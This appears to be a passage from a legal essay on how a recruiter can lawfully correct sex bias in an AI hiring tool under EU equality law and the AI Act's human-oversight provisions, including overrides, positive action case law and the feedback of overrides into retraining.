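Removing the penalty corrects every score without the recruiter needing to know anyone's sex. It helps more women than men only because the penalty had lowered more women's scores. The bonus leaves the scores of women with career breaks too low, gives the other women points they never lost, and does nothing for the ten men. It also treats people differently because of their sex, so it would need to qualify as lawful positive action.

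The recruiter can do more than ignore a break. The Bremen law in *Kalanke* counted skills from family work or unpaid activity as qualifications if they were useful in the job, and the Court's ruling did not affect that provision. An applicant of either sex who ran a food bank during a three-year break may deserve extra credit for it.

If the recruiter rereads only the applications of rejected women, a man with the same score loses a chance at reconsideration because of his sex. Rereading all 56 applications with a career break, regardless of sex, avoids this and would take 4 hours and 40 minutes at five minutes each. The recruiter may still reverse more rejections of women than of men. A rejected man might then suspect discrimination, but the firm could answer him with the recorded reason for each override.

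Weerts and colleagues argue that the law should also allow some corrections that take account of sex, namely those for measurement bias, where the data misrepresent people's abilities, as the managers' prejudiced decisions do. Leaving a model trained on such data uncorrected gives men an unfair advantage. They see correcting it as a way to avoid discrimination, and think courts should not apply the strict rules on positive action to it.

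Their best example is the dating app Breeze, which asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute found in 2023 that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to take measures. However, the Institute's opinions are not binding, and a dating app, unlike an employer, has no fixed number of interview places to share out.

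The wording of the directive offers some support for such a correction, because it compares people "in a comparable situation". If managers had taken exactly five points off every woman for being a woman, a woman with 70 points and a man with 75 would be equally able. Giving her five points back would only put her level with him.

Prejudice is rarely so uniform, though. Weerts and colleagues point out that we cannot tell from the data alone how much of a gap comes from mismeasurement and how much from unequal opportunities, or who was mismeasured. A model that forces equal selection rates may therefore overcorrect. They also doubt that courts would accept a fixed bonus for one sex, even if it made the scores more accurate on average. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice rejected the use of sex in setting insurance premiums, although insurers had argued that it helped predict risk.

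A firm that wanted to correct women's scores as a group would therefore need strong evidence of how the error arose, and would still be taking a legal risk. A recruiter who only senses that the tool scores women unfairly low does not have that evidence.

### Overriding a model tuned for equal outcomes

The software company may try to remove the bias before the recruiter sees a ranking, for example by tuning the model to recommend 24 men and 24 women. Under Article 14(4)(d), the recruiter must still be able to disregard the output. If the recruiter replaces six of the women with six men, the shortlist returns to 30 men and 18 women, and the 12-point gap returns with it, even though the recruiter accepted 42 of the 48 recommendations.

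*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failures of human oversight, interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override a system, not that a person be present. On this reading, the software company may not protect its tuning by locking the ranking. Nor could the firm easily forbid overrides, because Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary authority. But neither article specifies how often a recruiter should use this power. The firm could ask the recruiter for a reason related to the application, have a colleague reread some of the swaps, or show the recruiter how the swaps change selection rates.

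How the company tuned the model determines whether the six swaps make the shortlist less fair. If it replaced the managers' old decisions with the results of a fair work test, the new ranking is probably more accurate, and a recruiter who replaces women with men on a hunch brings back the old bias. If the company set a lower pass mark for women, the ranking resembles a quota, and the recruiter might be giving six better-qualified men the individual assessment that *Marschall* requires.

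A middle option is for the company to use data on sex while training the model, for instance by including more examples of women, but not to use an applicant's sex to calculate a score. Weerts and colleagues consider this easier to defend, because it may make scores more accurate for women without making them less accurate for men. The recruiter cannot tell from the ranking alone which method the company used, so the instructions for use should explain it.

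The firm is responsible to the applicants in every case. If the recruiter swapped the women out because of prejudice, those women can bring a claim against the firm. If the company's lower pass mark for women was unlawful, a man who lost an interview can also bring a claim, and the firm probably cannot argue in its defence that it did not know about the pass mark.

Under the AI Act, responsibility is more divided. The Act requires the software company to allow for overrides, which makes them part of the tool's intended use, so the company should consider under Article 9 how they might affect fundamental rights. It would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that it delivered a fair model and the recruiter made the results unfair. The company's screen could even prompt overrides. If it displayed each applicant's original score next to the adjusted rank, the women might seem to have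 been moved up unfairly. If the screen was sound and the firm had assigned an untrained recruiter, the firm would be mostly at fault.

Overrides can also change the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks whether companies have a mechanism for using people's disagreements with the AI in later updates. Such a mechanism is useful if recruiters are correcting real mistakes. But if the six swaps became training data, the next version might favor men again. The software company would need to check the overrides for bias first, as it would with any other training data.

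### Contradictions in the law and problems in practice

Weerts and colleagues say companies are in a "double bind", because the law prohibits discrimination but also strictly limits what they can do to prevent it. They think interpreting the law better would remove much of the conflict. In their view, lawyers too readily treat fairness measures as positive action because they assume the data, model and decision rule were neutral to begin with. Weerts and colleagues also consider the line between avoiding discrimination and positive action partly artificial, since it depends on which version of society one takes as the starting point. They would prefer a positive duty to prevent discrimination, under which a company would have to justify, for example, training a tool on past hiring decisions that favoured men.

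Meding is more cautious. The AI Act might take precedence as the more specific law on the matters it covers, with equality law governing the rest, but the courts have not settled how the two fit together. Even with that division, the recruiter has to comply with both laws in the same decision.

The recruiter can usually correct for bias lawfully. The Act does not require overseers to equalise selection rates, so the recruiter never has to favour women to comply with Article 14. Equality law does not stop the recruiter from correcting a score for a reason that would apply equally to a man. The two laws would conflict only if a court held that effective oversight requires equal outcomes, and nothing in the text of Article 14 suggests this.

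Some of the difficulty comes from the law itself. Article 4a keeps sensitive data from the company that could use them to repair the model, and the directives and case law restrict preferences for a group even when that group has been treated unfairly. Article 14(4)(d) protects a recruiter's power to undo good corrections as well as bad ones. The single-case problem is mostly practical, because the firm can already count men and women and can assign that task to someone other than the recruiter.

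The hardest case is when the firm knows that women's scores are too low but cannot tell which scores are wrong, or by how much. The recruiter then cannot correct individual errors, and raising every woman's score would be legally risky. The safest course is to stop relying on the score until the software company has retrained the model on a better measure of ability. The recruiter can recommend this, but only the firm and the software company can carry it out.
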